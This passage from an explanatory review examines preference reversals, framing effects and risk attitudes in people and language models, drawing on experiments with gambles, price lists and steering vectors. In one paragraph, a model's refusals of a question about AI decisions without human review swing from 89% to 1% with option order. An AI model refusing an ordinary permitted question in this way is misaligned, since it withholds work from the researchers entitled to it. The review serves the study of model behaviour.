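The theory predicts that changing the unit of value can remove the reversals. Shubatt and Yang tested this with 151 people, using three P-bets and three $-bets like the ones above, along with versions that paid 1.6 times as much. Clear majorities chose the P-bets. Participants who valued the bets in money gave the $-bets higher prices on average. Others stated a probability equivalent, the chance of winning $24 that they found exactly as good as the bet. The $-bets are easier to compare with a chance of winning $24 because they also offer a small chance of a large prize. These participants valued the P-bets more highly, in line with the choices.

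Attention to the prize could explain this result too, because a question about probabilities draws attention to probabilities. But participants' reports of their own uncertainty support Shubatt and Yang's account. Average reported uncertainty was 56% higher for $-bets than for P-bets when people valued the bets in money, and 16% lower when they used probabilities. People who were less sure of their money prices also reversed more often, though that difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065). Another test would put more of the $-bet list's rows at low amounts. If people drift towards the middle row, the $-bet's price should fall, but if they focus on the $23.50 prize, it should stay much the same.

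### Noise without bias

O'Donoghue and colleagues consider the simpler possibility that choices and prices are both unbiased but one is noisier. Suppose a person's true certainty equivalent for the even chance of $100 is $38, and we compare the gamble with a sure $40. If random errors in choices have a standard deviation of $2, the person takes the $40 about 84% of the time. If errors in stated prices have a standard deviation of $8, the person states a price below $40 only about 60% of the time. A researcher who expected equal percentages would wrongly conclude that the person is more risk-averse when choosing.

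In this example, both percentages are above 50%. If a person's errors are as likely to be too high as too low, their two percentages must be on the same side of 50%. For the rule to hold across a group, tastes must also be spread symmetrically and be unrelated to the errors. The two percentages were on opposite sides in 45% of the 323 experiments, but the violation was too large to be sampling error in only 20%. Assuming only that each person's errors were symmetric, O'Donoghue and colleagues could reject stable preferences in just 3%.

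Passing these tests is weak evidence that preferences are stable, because even the strictest one permits half of all possible combinations of percentages. O'Donoghue and colleagues also analysed 424 experiments in which the same people made choices and gave valuations. They divided the experiments into 84 groups and assumed that tastes and errors were normally distributed. In about 80% of the groups, they rejected the hypothesis that choices and valuations reflected the same average preferences, but choices were more risk-averse in only about half. Choices tended to be more cautious when people compared a sure amount with a two-outcome gamble, and valuations tended to be more cautious when the gamble had three outcomes. These experiments were not designed to study reversals, so they provide little evidence about P-bets and $-bets.

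Shubatt and Yang's results are harder to explain with unbiased noise. Most of their participants chose the P-bet, but the median price was higher for the $-bet in almost every pair. Random errors that are equally likely in either direction should not move the median price.

### Reversals in four language models

A preregistered experiment reported in 2026 found the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of P-bets and $-bets, with top prizes from about $10 to $33. In some pairs the bets had nearly equal expected values, and in others one bet had a modest advantage. Eight more pairs, in which one gamble was better in every respect, served as a check.

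For each pair, the experimenter asked a model which gamble it preferred and, in separate calls, what price it would sell each one for. The model had no memory of its other answers. The experimenter asked each question 10 times in each of three prompt formats, at both the lowest and highest reasoning settings of each model, for a total of 25,920 calls. The main format gave probabilities as decimals, another gave them as fractions, and a third described the gambles in terms of ownership.

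The rate of inconsistency was the chance that a randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices would disagree. If c is the proportion of choices for the P-bet and q is the probability that the P-bet gets the higher price, with ties split evenly, the rate is

c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q.

The first term is the usual reversal and the second is the opposite one. The results for the main format were as follows.

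| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P-bet, priced the $-bet higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the $-bet, priced the P-bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total | 48.4% | 30.7% |

A model that answered every question at random would reverse 50% of the time, so the total of 48.4% is unremarkable by itself. The imbalance between the two kinds of reversal is better evidence. The difference between them equals c − q, the rate at which the models chose the P-bet minus the rate at which they priced it higher. This was 29 percentage points at the lowest setting and 20 at the highest. The models were rarely inconsistent when one gamble was clearly better, so they could usually compare gambles that involved no trade-off between probability and prize.

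More reasoning reduced the inconsistency in all four models, most in Claude and least in GPT-5.5. The highest reasoning settings produced nearly ten times as much visible text on average, which might account for some of the improvement. But Gemini became more consistent even though its visible answers got slightly shorter. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a comparison of 20 models, also found that reasoning models made more rational choices between gambles than conversational ones. Greater capability may not remove reversals, though. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that models' answers to questions about preferences became more like people's as the models became larger or more advanced.

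These averages don't rule out unbiased noise. A model that always chose the P-bet and priced it higher half the time would have an inconsistency rate of 50%, all in the usual direction, without breaking the 50% rule. Testing that rule requires comparing the two percentages for each pair of gambles.

Splitting ties evenly can also exaggerate the inconsistency. Many of the models that Erdem and Ashok tested priced gambles at their expected value. Such a model would give the same price to two gambles with the same expected value. If it then always chose the P-bet, perhaps just to break the tie, the formula would give a rate of 50%, even though choosing either of two equally valued gambles is consistent. This problem affects only pairs that the experimenter counted as tied, which were those with prices within 25 cents of each other.

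Models may also confuse selling a gamble with issuing one. The CARA agent with α = 0.01 would sell the P-bet in Shubatt and Yang's pair for $4.46 and the $-bet for $4.06, so it prefers the P-bet. But it would charge $4.47 to issue the P-bet and $4.91 to issue the $-bet, because promising someone the larger prize exposes it to more risk. A researcher who took these issuing prices for selling prices would report a preference reversal when the agent had only misunderstood the question.

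The experimenter offers other explanations, including attention to the prize and the possibility that models learned the pattern from published examples of preference reversal. Models might also have several ways of answering, each consistent in itself, and the prompt might affect which one they use. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show whether a model would contradict itself within one conversation, where it could see its earlier answers. No model fully refused to answer, and the software failed to read only nine answers, so missing data are unlikely to matter. But the results appeared in a forum post, with a preprint that its author called a work in progress, and no independent replication seems to have been published.

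### Prices and choices as guides to steering

In an experiment on changing a model's attitude to risk, Zhu and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, for its buying prices for gambles. They also had it choose repeatedly between gambles of the same kind.

In each round, the model chose between two gambles. The program kept the one it chose, replaced the other with a random new gamble, and asked again, for 3,000 choices in all. The method assumes that each gamble z has some strength π(z), and that the model switches from z to a new gamble z′ with probability

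π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′)).

The share of time that the program spends on each kind of gamble should indicate that gamble's strength. In the long run, a gamble twice as strong as another should come up twice as often. The choices showed finer differences in preference than the prices did. Neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory matched the overall pattern of preferences found from the choices.

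Zhu and colleagues then looked for patterns in the model's activations that predicted each measure. They added these patterns, called steering vectors, to the activations to make the model more risk-seeking, or subtracted them to make it more risk-averse. For comparison, they made another vector from lists of words about risk and safety. The price and choice vectors were not interchangeable. Their correlation was −0.63 in the model's first layer and rose to 0.64 by layer 41.

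The choice-based and price-based vectors both changed the model's choices in four standard gambling problems, while the word-based vector had little effect. The choice-based vector had a clearer advantage when the model rated the riskiness of 150 real activities, such as bungee jumping and betting on horses. It changed the ratings more than the price-based vector in both directions, though only slightly more when steering towards risk-seeking. When steering towards risk aversion, the price-based vector did worse than even the word-based vector.

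A smaller version of the model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, always chose the risky option in the four gambling problems, so none of the vectors made much difference there. For the ratings of activities, the choice-based vector again worked best and the price-based one worst.

These results favour choices as a guide to steering, but they don't show that choices measure risk preferences more accurately. A vector could change ratings strongly for reasons unrelated to the model's attitude to gambles. Prices and choices also weren't compared under the same conditions, because the prices were for buying a gamble and the choices were about receiving one. Asking for selling prices would remove that difference.

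### Predicting choices from prices

If a model reverses its preferences, a researcher can't safely use its prices to predict which gamble it will choose. The prediction is most likely to be wrong when one gamble will probably pay a modest amount and the other has a small chance of paying much more. Prices should predict choices better when one gamble is clearly superior, as the check pairs suggest.

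AI models' choices can follow a fairly consistent ranking. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking to each of seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes, and these rankings correctly predicted an average of 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. The outcomes were things like countries and policies, so the accuracy might be lower for gambles.

A researcher could test a stated selling price of $38 for the even chance of $100 by offering the model the gamble or a sure $30, and then the gamble or a sure $45, each in a new conversation. The model should take the gamble over $30 and take the $45 over the gamble. If it takes the gamble both times, the stated price is lower than the amount it needs to give up the gamble in a choice. An estimate of α from the $38 price would then make the model look more risk-averse than it is in its choices, and the payment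 calculated from the formula in *Risk-Averse AIs* could be too small.

Which measure to use depends on what the model will do. Choices suit an agent that picks investments, and prices suit one that negotiates sales. An agent that does both could accept a series of trades that is certain to lose money. Suppose it owns the $-bet, prefers the P-bet in a direct choice, and values the $-bet at $6 and the P-bet at $4, whether buying or selling. A trader could give it the P-bet in exchange for the $-bet, buy back the P-bet for $4, and sell it the $-bet again for $6. The agent would then have the same bet as before and $2 less.

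## How the direction and format of the question change the answer

An agent can give inconsistent answers about the same gamble when the question changes. A researcher can ask what sum is worth as much to the agent as a 50% chance of $100, or name a sum and ask what probability of winning $100 would be worth as much. The researcher can also present the sure amounts in rising or falling order, describe the payoffs as gains or losses, and ask for a number or a choice. An agent with stable risk preferences should give consistent answers in every case.

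### Asking for a probability

The questions so far have mostly fixed the chance of winning and looked for a sure amount to match it. The probability equivalent reverses this. It is the chance of winning $100 that the agent finds exactly as good as a fixed sum c, so it is the p that satisfies

p × u(w + 100) + (1 − p) × u(w) = u(w + c).

An agent that finds the even gamble exactly as good as $38 should answer 50% when c is $38. For the CARA agent with α = 0.01, p is (1 − exp(−0.38)) / (1 − exp(−1)) = 0.316/0.632 = 50%. The agent that values every dollar equally but gives an even chance a weight of 0.38 also answers 50%, because 50% is the probability it weights at 0.38. So neither curved utility nor distorted probabilities can explain a different answer.

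People give different answers depending on whether they are asked for a sum or a probability. In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (1985), John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker asked students one kind of question, then used each student's answer to set up the other kind. The second answer often failed to match the value given in the first question, and the errors were systematic. For gains, people looked more risk-averse when they stated probabilities than when they stated sums.

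Hershey and Schoemaker's preferred explanation was that a fixed sure sum becomes a reference point. Suppose we offer the agent that counts losses double but otherwise values every dollar equally a choice between the even gamble and a sure sum, either one as a gift. It switches to the sure sum at $50. If we then ask what chance p of $100 is as good as a sure $50, it may treat the $50 as already its own. The gamble then offers a gain of $50 or a loss of $50, so p must satisfy p × 50 = 2 × (1 − p) × 50, and the agent answers 67%. A researcher who fitted CARA utility to that answer would get an α of 0.014 and predict a price of $34 for the even gamble, which the agent values at $50.

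The reverse question can also reveal that a language model uses different methods to set prices and probabilities. A model that multiplies probability by prize will answer 38% for a sure $38. If the same model priced the even gamble at $38, perhaps because people often give such prices, its price implies risk aversion and its probability implies risk neutrality. An answer of 50% is ambiguous, because a model might also give 50% as a default. Asking about other sums avoids this problem. The CARA agent should match $20 with 29% and $80 with 87%, whereas a risk-neutral agent should answer 20% and 80%.

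### Rising lists, falling lists and single rows

A price list can rise from low sums or fall from high ones. An agent that tends to repeat its last answer will switch late in both directions. If it values the even gamble at $38 and needs an extra $5 before it changes its answer, it switches at $43 on a rising list and at $33 on a falling one. Averaging the two switch points recovers the $38. The effect can't arise if a model gets each row in a new conversation, because it doesn't see its earlier answers.

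Showing all the rows at once creates a different problem, since the range of the list may influence the answer. Shubatt and Yang noted that people who are unsure tend to switch near the middle. Mikaelson and colleagues usually give each row separately for this reason, but they also compared the two methods on a series of OpenAI models. The older models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all eleven sure amounts together. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that seeing the options together makes it easier to compute and compare expected values. But their list runs from 5 to 15 tokens, so its middle equals the gamble's expected value of 10. A model that switched near the middle would look risk neutral without calculating anything. A list from 2 to 12 tokens would separate the two explanations, because its middle would be 7 while the expected value stayed at 10.

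Even a single row has an order, since one option has to come first. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* tested the effect of order by giving 20 models and 360 people in the United States the same three pairs of gambles in several formats. Each model answered each prompt ten times. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, gave almost the same answers in either order. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, often changed their choice when the options changed places, more so than people did.

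The order of the options can also determine whether a model answers at all. Mikaelson and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis because of its refusals. When asked to choose how many decisions an AI could make without human review, it refused 89% of the time if the gamble came first and 1% of the time if the sure option came first. Averaging its remaining answers across both orders would mix two very different samples.

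**Histories instead of probabilities.** *Mind the (DH) Gap!* also replaced stated probabilities with a record of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Conversational models then chose much more like people and less like an agent that maximises expected payoff, while reasoning models changed only moderately. Some change may be justified, because a short record may not match the true odds. In the paper's example, a 70% chance of $100 appears as 15 wins in 20 trials, which implies an average payoff of $75 instead of $70.

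### Rewording one gamble

The most thorough test of wording comes from Mikaelson and colleagues, who kept the token gamble and its eleven sure amounts but changed the prompt in several ways:

- They reversed the order of the options, and showed the eleven choices together or separately.
- They asked for the choice as multiple choice, as free text or in JSON, a standard data format.
- They reworded the prompt without meaning to change its content, for example by writing "5 in 10 times" for 50%, or by imitating a legal document, a game show or a detective novel. They report 37 of these structural versions, although their appendix lists only 31.
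- They tried 31 semantic versions, one of them the unchanged prompt and the rest with an added sentence. Some sentences were irrelevant, such as "It is a Tuesday." Others mentioned what most people choose, who would see the answer or what the tokens were for.

They ran the full set on four recent models. The first row of results below is the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent when a model gets the same prompt repeatedly. The other rows give the largest difference between versions of the prompt. For the two kinds of rewording, this covers only the steadiest 80% of versions. All figures are in tokens.

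| What varied | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt) | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Structural wording | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Semantic wording | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choices together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Response format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

The preprint's text describes Opus 5 as substantially more stable than the other models. That must be a mistake, because these figures are spreads, so a smaller number means a more stable model, and Opus 5 has the largest in every row. Its certainty equivalent changes by 1.459 tokens depending on whether the choices are shown together or separately. Scaled to the $100 gamble, that is about $7, more than half of the CARA agent's $12 risk premium.

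A consistent agent could have good reason to respond to some of the changes in wording. Some structural versions add the sentence "YOUR goal is to maximize YOUR Tokens", and a cautious agent might reasonably take more risk after reading it. One semantic version makes the tokens convertible to computing credits and another makes them useless, so an agent could value them differently even if its attitude to risk stayed the same. Part of Opus 5's spread may be a sensible response to new information, but new information can't explain why the order of the options matters.

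Mikaelson and colleagues also ran fifteen OpenAI models without extended reasoning, covering five generations from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 in up to three sizes. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller models changed less steadily. The "mini" line rose from 7.23 to a slightly risk-seeking 10.02 in one generation, and the "nano" line fell from 8.97 to 7.06 by GPT-5.4. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of neutrality. Spreads mostly shrank over the same period, but some widened in the smaller models around GPT-5.4, which Mikaelson and colleagues can't explain.

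Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the two trends have one cause, because a model that calculates the expected value gets the same result however the prompt is worded. Older models were also closer to risk-neutral when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. But models can give steady answers without being risk-neutral. In realistic stories where a low outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, models were risk-averse, yet rewording moved their switching points by only 1% to 6% of the range of sure amounts. The shift was 15% to 24% in stories that gave a low number with no stated consequence. The team tentatively suggests that models are steady whenever the prompt points clearly to one rule, whether that rule is "take the higher average" or "never cross this line".

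### Why 9.49 tokens counts as neutral

A risk-neutral model can have a certainty equivalent of about 9.5 for this gamble, even though the expected value is 10, because the sure amounts go up in whole tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the share of sure choices at each amount. If x is the sure amount rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the fitted probability of choosing it is

1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x))).

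The curve crosses 50% at x = −b₀/b₁, and converting that value back into tokens gives the estimated certainty equivalent. For a risk-neutral model, the estimate depends on what the model chooses when the sure amount is 10 tokens, which equals the gamble's expected value. The estimate is near 9.5 if the model always takes the sure amount in that case, near 10.5 if it always gambles, and near 10 if it picks at random.

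Llama 4 Maverick had a certainty equivalent of 10.44 tokens when choosing for itself and 9.58 when choosing for a human. The difference is statistically reliable, and Mikaelson and colleagues report it as greater caution on a person's behalf. But both figures also fit a risk-neutral model that breaks ties one way for itself and the other way for people. Tie-breaking can't explain the results for Opus 5 and Kimi K3, whose certainty equivalents for a human were below 8.

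Whole-token steps also hide mild risk aversion. Any agent with a certainty equivalent between 9 and 10 tokens makes the same eleven choices as a risk-neutral one. For the $100 gamble, the equivalent range is $45 to $50. An agent that values the even chance of $100 at $46 would therefore look risk-neutral, although its α under CARA utility would be about 0.003. Under the formula in *Risk-Averse AIs*, the necessary offer to that agent would be about $1,200, whereas a risk-neutral AI would need a promise of more than half the universe.

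### New payoffs, beneficiaries and stories

In a second phase, Mikaelson and colleagues gave the tokens a use. More tokens would bring the model or another AI more processors or stronger steering towards helpful behaviour. For a human, each token was worth $10. All of the nine models except GPT-5.6 Sol responded to at least one of these changes, usually by becoming more cautious. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a statistically reliable shift, and 18 of those were towards the sure amount.

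Opus 5 became more cautious about its own payoffs, by 0.51 tokens when they brought processors and by 1.06 tokens when they brought steering. Its choices for a human were already cautious and hardly changed when the tokens became money. Kimi K3, by contrast, took slightly more risk with a person's tokens once they were worth dollars.

These shifts reflect both the model's attitude to risk and how much it values the payoff. The prompts give no exchange rate between tokens and processors or steering, so a model might assume that the first few tokens provide most of the benefit. It would then prefer a sure 9 tokens to a 50% chance of 20, even if it were risk-neutral about the benefit. The money version states a rate, but it also turns a game for tokens into a gamble for $200.

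The effect of the beneficiary varied more between models. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had a certainty equivalent of 8.34 tokens when the beneficiary was a human and about 9.5 when it was the model itself or another AI. Gemini 3.8 Flash's certainty equivalent was 9.50 for itself and 9.10 for a human. For Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B, it did not differ meaningfully by beneficiary. Switching from plain tokens for the model to money for a person made every model with usable results more cautious except GPT-5.6 Sol. This combined effect was roughly the sum of the effects of changing the beneficiary and the payoff separately.

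Mikaelson and colleagues wrote thirteen stories, six about human affairs and seven about AI systems, to test models on choices closer to real decisions. Most of the models they compared were close to risk-neutral in most of the stories, but Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse in only one, where the model manages a teachers' pension fund and chooses between a sure annual return for ten years and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year.

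The pension story understates how cautious those models are about the fund's final value. Mikaelson and colleagues treat a sure return of 7% as neutral because it is the average of 12% and 2%, but returns compound. Over ten years, a dollar grows to $3.11 at 12% and to $1.22 at 2%. The average is $2.16, which would take a sure return of about 8% to match. A manager who is neutral about the final sum should therefore choose the gamble over a sure 7.5%. One with logarithmic utility should switch to the sure return at about 6.9%, but Opus 5 sometimes took a sure 5%.

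In another story, an AI can either accept a fixed number of decisions it may make without human review or gamble on a higher or lower number. In one run, Opus 5 chose a sure 14 decisions in every 100 over an even chance of 80 or 10, which averages 45. It wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. If so, the choice is weak evidence about its risk preferences, because an agent that doesn't want more of something has no reason to gamble for it.

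The size of the gamble can also change the answer. With dollar gambles, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at an expected value of $10 but gave up about 8% of the expected value at $10 million. The prompt stated the expected value, so a failure to calculate it can't explain the difference. A model can therefore give the same answer to dozens of rewordings of one small gamble and a different answer when the gamble is larger. The dollar prompt also asked the model to accept or reject each sure sum instead of choosing between options A and B, so it is risky to compare the dollar results directly with the token results.

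### Describing payoffs as gains or as losses

Suppose an agent has $100 and must choose between a sure gain of $45 and an even chance of gaining $100 or nothing. Now suppose it has $200 and must choose between a sure loss of $55 and an even chance of losing $100 or nothing. In both cases, the sure option leaves it with $145, and the gamble leaves it with either $100 or $200 at even odds. An agent that cares only about final wealth must therefore make the same choice both times. The logarithmic agent, for example, takes the sure option in each case, because it would give up the gamble for any final wealth above $141.42.

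People tend to take a sure gain but gamble to avoid a sure loss. With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, an even chance of gaining $100 is worth about $37, and an even chance of losing $100 is as bad as a sure loss of about $41. So the typical person in their study would accept a final $137 instead of the gamble when it is described as a possible gain, but would want $159 when it is described as a possible loss, which is $22 more for the same gamble. This effect differs from the gap between buying and selling prices, since the agent doesn't buy or sell anything.

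*Mind the (DH) Gap!* compared gains and losses in another way. Its score for each pair of gambles is

1 − |g − (1 − l)|,

where g is how often the agent chooses one particular gamble when the payoffs are gains, and l is how often it chooses the same gamble when they are losses. Reasoning models scored high, people came fairly close to them, and conversational models scored much lower. The paper calls the human result surprising.

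The formula may explain some of the surprise. It gives the highest score to an agent that reverses its choice when gains become losses, as an agent that maximises expected payoff should. But someone who follows the classic human pattern of playing safe with gains and gambling with losses also reverses. The CARA agent with α = 0.01 prefers a sure gain of $45 to an even chance of gaining $100, and a sure loss of $45 to an even chance of losing $100. It scores zero because it makes the cautious choice both times, as its utility function requires. A low score is therefore evidence against expected-payoff maximisation, but a risk-averse model could get one without being inconsistent.

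A simpler change is to state the chance of failure instead of the chance of success. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 240 invented decisions about health, finance, careers and consumer rights. One version of a prompt might give an 80% chance of success, and another a 20% chance of not succeeding. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered yes, no or uncertain.

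Giving the chance of failure instead of the chance of success changed the answer in 32.4% of cases. The answer switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of cases, and all the other changes were into or out of "uncertain". The most common change was from "uncertain" when the prompt gave the chance of success to "no" when it gave the chance of failure. Random variation explains only a small part of these changes. In a follow-up with three of the models, repeating a prompt changed the answer about 7% of the time, while switching between success and failure changed it about 34% of the time.

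Zhang and colleagues measured advice, so their results don't translate into a price for the $100 gamble. But the results do suggest that a question with only two permitted answers could hide some of the effect. A model that would have said "uncertain" must choose one of the two answers, and a small shift in its leaning may not change which one it gives. Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced the effect. The answer then changed in only 6.7% of cases, about the same as when one prompt was repeated. Telling the model to work out both probabilities for itself helped less, and the answer changed in 22.8% of cases. The basic token prompt already states both probabilities, as "50% chance of receiving 20 Tokens, 50% chance of receiving 0 Tokens."

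### The same decision as insurance, a bet or a contract

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave small models decisions with two possible mistakes, acting when an event doesn't happen and failing to act when it does. If the first costs a and the second costs b, acting has the lower expected cost when the probability of the event is at least

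a / (a + b).

If unnecessary help for a student costs 100 and failing to help one who drops out costs 1,000, helping has the lower expected cost when the probability of dropping out is above a threshold of 100/1,100, or about 9%. Yamin and colleagues described each decision in eight ways that kept the threshold the same, including as insurance, a bet, a trading contract and a choice between a sure and an uncertain payment. They tested six models with between 2 and 12 billion parameters on 200 cases from 20 datasets, using five pairs of costs.

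Each model stated the probability of the event and then chose an action in the same response, so the two can be compared. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probabilities they had just given. Writing out their reasoning cut this share to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models. The stated probabilities also changed when the prompt mentioned costs, although the evidence about the event stayed the same.

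Yamin and colleagues trained models to keep their original probabilities and choose the action with the lower expected cost. The training helped, but less with unfamiliar descriptions. Models that answered directly chose about as well on new subjects as on familiar ones, but their probabilities drifted two to three times as far from the originals on the new subjects. When the training left out a whole class of description, these models still chose wrongly 16% to 43% of the time, which suggests that they had partly learned to handle particular kinds of wording. The main results pool the eight descriptions, so they don't show whether, for example, a description about insurance makes a model more cautious than one about a bet.

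A common threshold also assumes that the costs are in units of utility. If they are in dollars, a risk-averse agent should have different thresholds for different descriptions. Suppose insurance against a $100 loss costs $38. A risk-neutral agent buys it if the chance of the loss is above 38%, but the CARA agent with α = 0.01 buys it above 27%. Now suppose the choice is between a sure $38 and a gamble that pays $100 if the same event happens. The risk-neutral agent again switches at 38%, but the CARA agent takes the gamble only above 50%. Scoring both agents against the 38% threshold would count some of the CARA agent's choices as mistakes, while comparing its two thresholds would show its attitude to risk.

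### A number or a row of choices

The response formats that Mikaelson and colleagues compared all ask for a choice, so the small spreads between formats don't show that a model would give the same certainty equivalent if asked to state a number. Repeated choices also show how consistently a model chooses, which a single stated price doesn't. For example, two models might both have a certainty equivalent of $38 for the even chance of $100, and both might state that price when asked. But one might always choose the gamble over a sure $37 and always take a sure $39 over the gamble, while the other takes a sure $30 one time in five.

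As a sure sum increases, the share of people's choices that favor it over a gamble usually rises gradually. Mikaelson and colleagues found that most of the recent models switched abruptly from the gamble to the sure sum, but Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro switched gradually in several situations. For those three, one stated price would not reliably predict a single choice near the switching point.

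Asking a model to explain its choice can also change the choice. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, models were typically closer to maximising expected payoff when they had to give a one-sentence reason than when they gave no reason or, oddly, a mathematical one. The effect was larger for conversational models.

### Whether newer models are more neutral

Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that newer models are mostly steadier and more risk-neutral. Bini and colleagues found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Among the Claude models they tested, Claude 2 gave mainly human-like answers to one of six questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. The two studies used different tasks and different models, which may explain the apparent contradiction.

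The two studies' tasks measure different things. Bini and colleagues use questions that psychologists designed to lead people into mistakes, including one on gains and losses. In the classic version, which they quote, a person who has just received $1,000 chooses between a sure $500 and an even chance of another $1,000. A person who has received $2,000 then chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. In each question, both options have the same expected value, so a risk-neutral agent could choose either. Its answers would count as human-like if it took the sure gain and then gambled on the loss, as rational if it took the sure option both times, and as neither if it gambled both times. A model could therefore appear more risk-neutral in one study and more human-like in the other without any change in its preferences.

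Some evidence suggests that the task strongly affects a model's answers. The models in Erdem and Ashok's study, including GPT-4o, mostly priced simple numerical gambles at their expected value. But when Mikaelson and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 21 situations with various payoffs, beneficiaries and stories, the context changed its answers in 10.

The studies also tested different models. Bini and colleagues tested none newer than 2024, and their best ones, such as GPT-4, are about where Mikaelson and colleagues' range starts. Models may have become more human-like up to that point and more neutral afterwards. Bini and colleagues suspect that the earlier trend came partly from training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people like. Training in mathematical reasoning may have contributed to the later trend. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* compared open models from the same family and found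 that those with such training were much closer to maximising expected payoff. It also found that larger models tended to resemble both people and the expected-payoff maximiser more than smaller ones did, so the two trends can occur together.

The difference in tasks can't explain all of the disagreement, because Mikaelson and colleagues gave old and new OpenAI models the same gamble and the newer ones were more risk-neutral. This trend doesn't hold for every model or every kind of question. Opus 5 is clearly risk-averse, and GLM-5.2 and Llama 4 are more cautious about plain gambles than their predecessors. In the advice study, GPT-5 changed its answer between success and failure wordings 33% of the time, slightly more often than the older GPT-4.1-mini (29%).

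Giving the older study's questions to recent models would help settle the matter, as long as the sure option and the gamble no longer had equal expected values. If the first question offered a sure gain of $480 and the second a sure loss of $520, the final amounts would still be the same in both questions, and a risk-neutral model would gamble both times. A model with the human pattern would take the $480 in the first question and gamble in the second.

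## Whether an answer expresses a preference

Suppose a model prices the even chance of $100 at $38 in every wording and at every level of stated wealth. It then has a measured preference, which is a regular pattern in its answers and implies nothing about inner experience. To conclude that the model would be equally cautious with resources it controlled, a researcher has to assume three things:

1. The model finds a sure $38 exactly as good as the gamble.
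2. It arrives at $38 through its own attitude to risk, and not through a calculation or by imitating people.
3. The same attitude governs what it does when something is at stake.

Giving the same answer every time doesn't establish any of these, because a spreadsheet that multiplies probabilities by prizes does that too and has no attitude to risk.

### Prices for imaginary money

Under the BDM mechanism, stating an honest price is the best strategy only for an agent that wants the payoffs. A model that receives no money and has no use for it loses nothing by giving a selling price of $50 or $5 instead of an honest $38.

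The model may answer honestly anyway, since developers train models to be truthful. But an honest answer is accurate only if the model can tell what it would do. Dhoot and colleagues ask the model to imagine being an artificial agent with its own bank account, and their test items end with "If you were in this scenario, which option would you choose?" The model has to predict its behaviour in a situation it has probably never been in. People answering hypothetical questions also have to predict their own behaviour, but they have spent money before and can draw on that experience.

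Researchers could attach real consequences to the answer. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish offered Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, money to spend as it wished if it openly objected to a training task. Such an offer gives the model a reason to be honest only if it believes the offer and wants the money. The offer can also change what the price measures. If the model would give the money to a charity that buys mosquito nets, $100 buys about twice as many nets as $50, so a model that cares about nets should price the gamble at about $50, whatever its attitude to resources for itself.

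An experimenter could easily make the end of a conversation a real consequence of a model's answer. Dhoot and colleagues gave models 1,630 prompts, many of them about harmful or distressing subjects, and let them ask to leave after responding. The untrained models asked to leave in fewer than 1% of conversations, but they had nothing to gain by asking, because the test's standard message told them that their answer wouldn't affect the interaction.

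In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) think that future AIs may be hard to deceive with fake gambles. Developers who want to shape an AI's attitude to real resources might then have to offer it real ones, in amounts small enough to be safe and affordable. The paper's experiments use imaginary payoffs, as does nearly all research on models' risk preferences.

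### Risk neutrality or a solved exercise

A model that multiplies the probability by the prize will price an even chance of winning $100 at $50, regardless of its other dispositions. Economists usually treat a preference as a summary of choices, and on that view the model is risk-neutral. A fund manager who calculates the expected value of every trade and picks the one with the highest is also risk-neutral on that view, regardless of how she feels about risk or whether she uses a calculator.

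A question about the price of a gamble looks like a textbook exercise with one correct answer. A student who writes "$50" in an exam may still be risk-averse enough to buy insurance. The answer shows that the student can calculate an expected value, but it is weak evidence of how much risk the student would take.

The two views differ more on what the word "preference" means than on what to expect from a model. On either view, it matters in practice whether the model still maximises expected value when the problem stops looking like an exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral about tokens but cautious with a pension fund, so its answers about tokens are a poor guide to its choices elsewhere.

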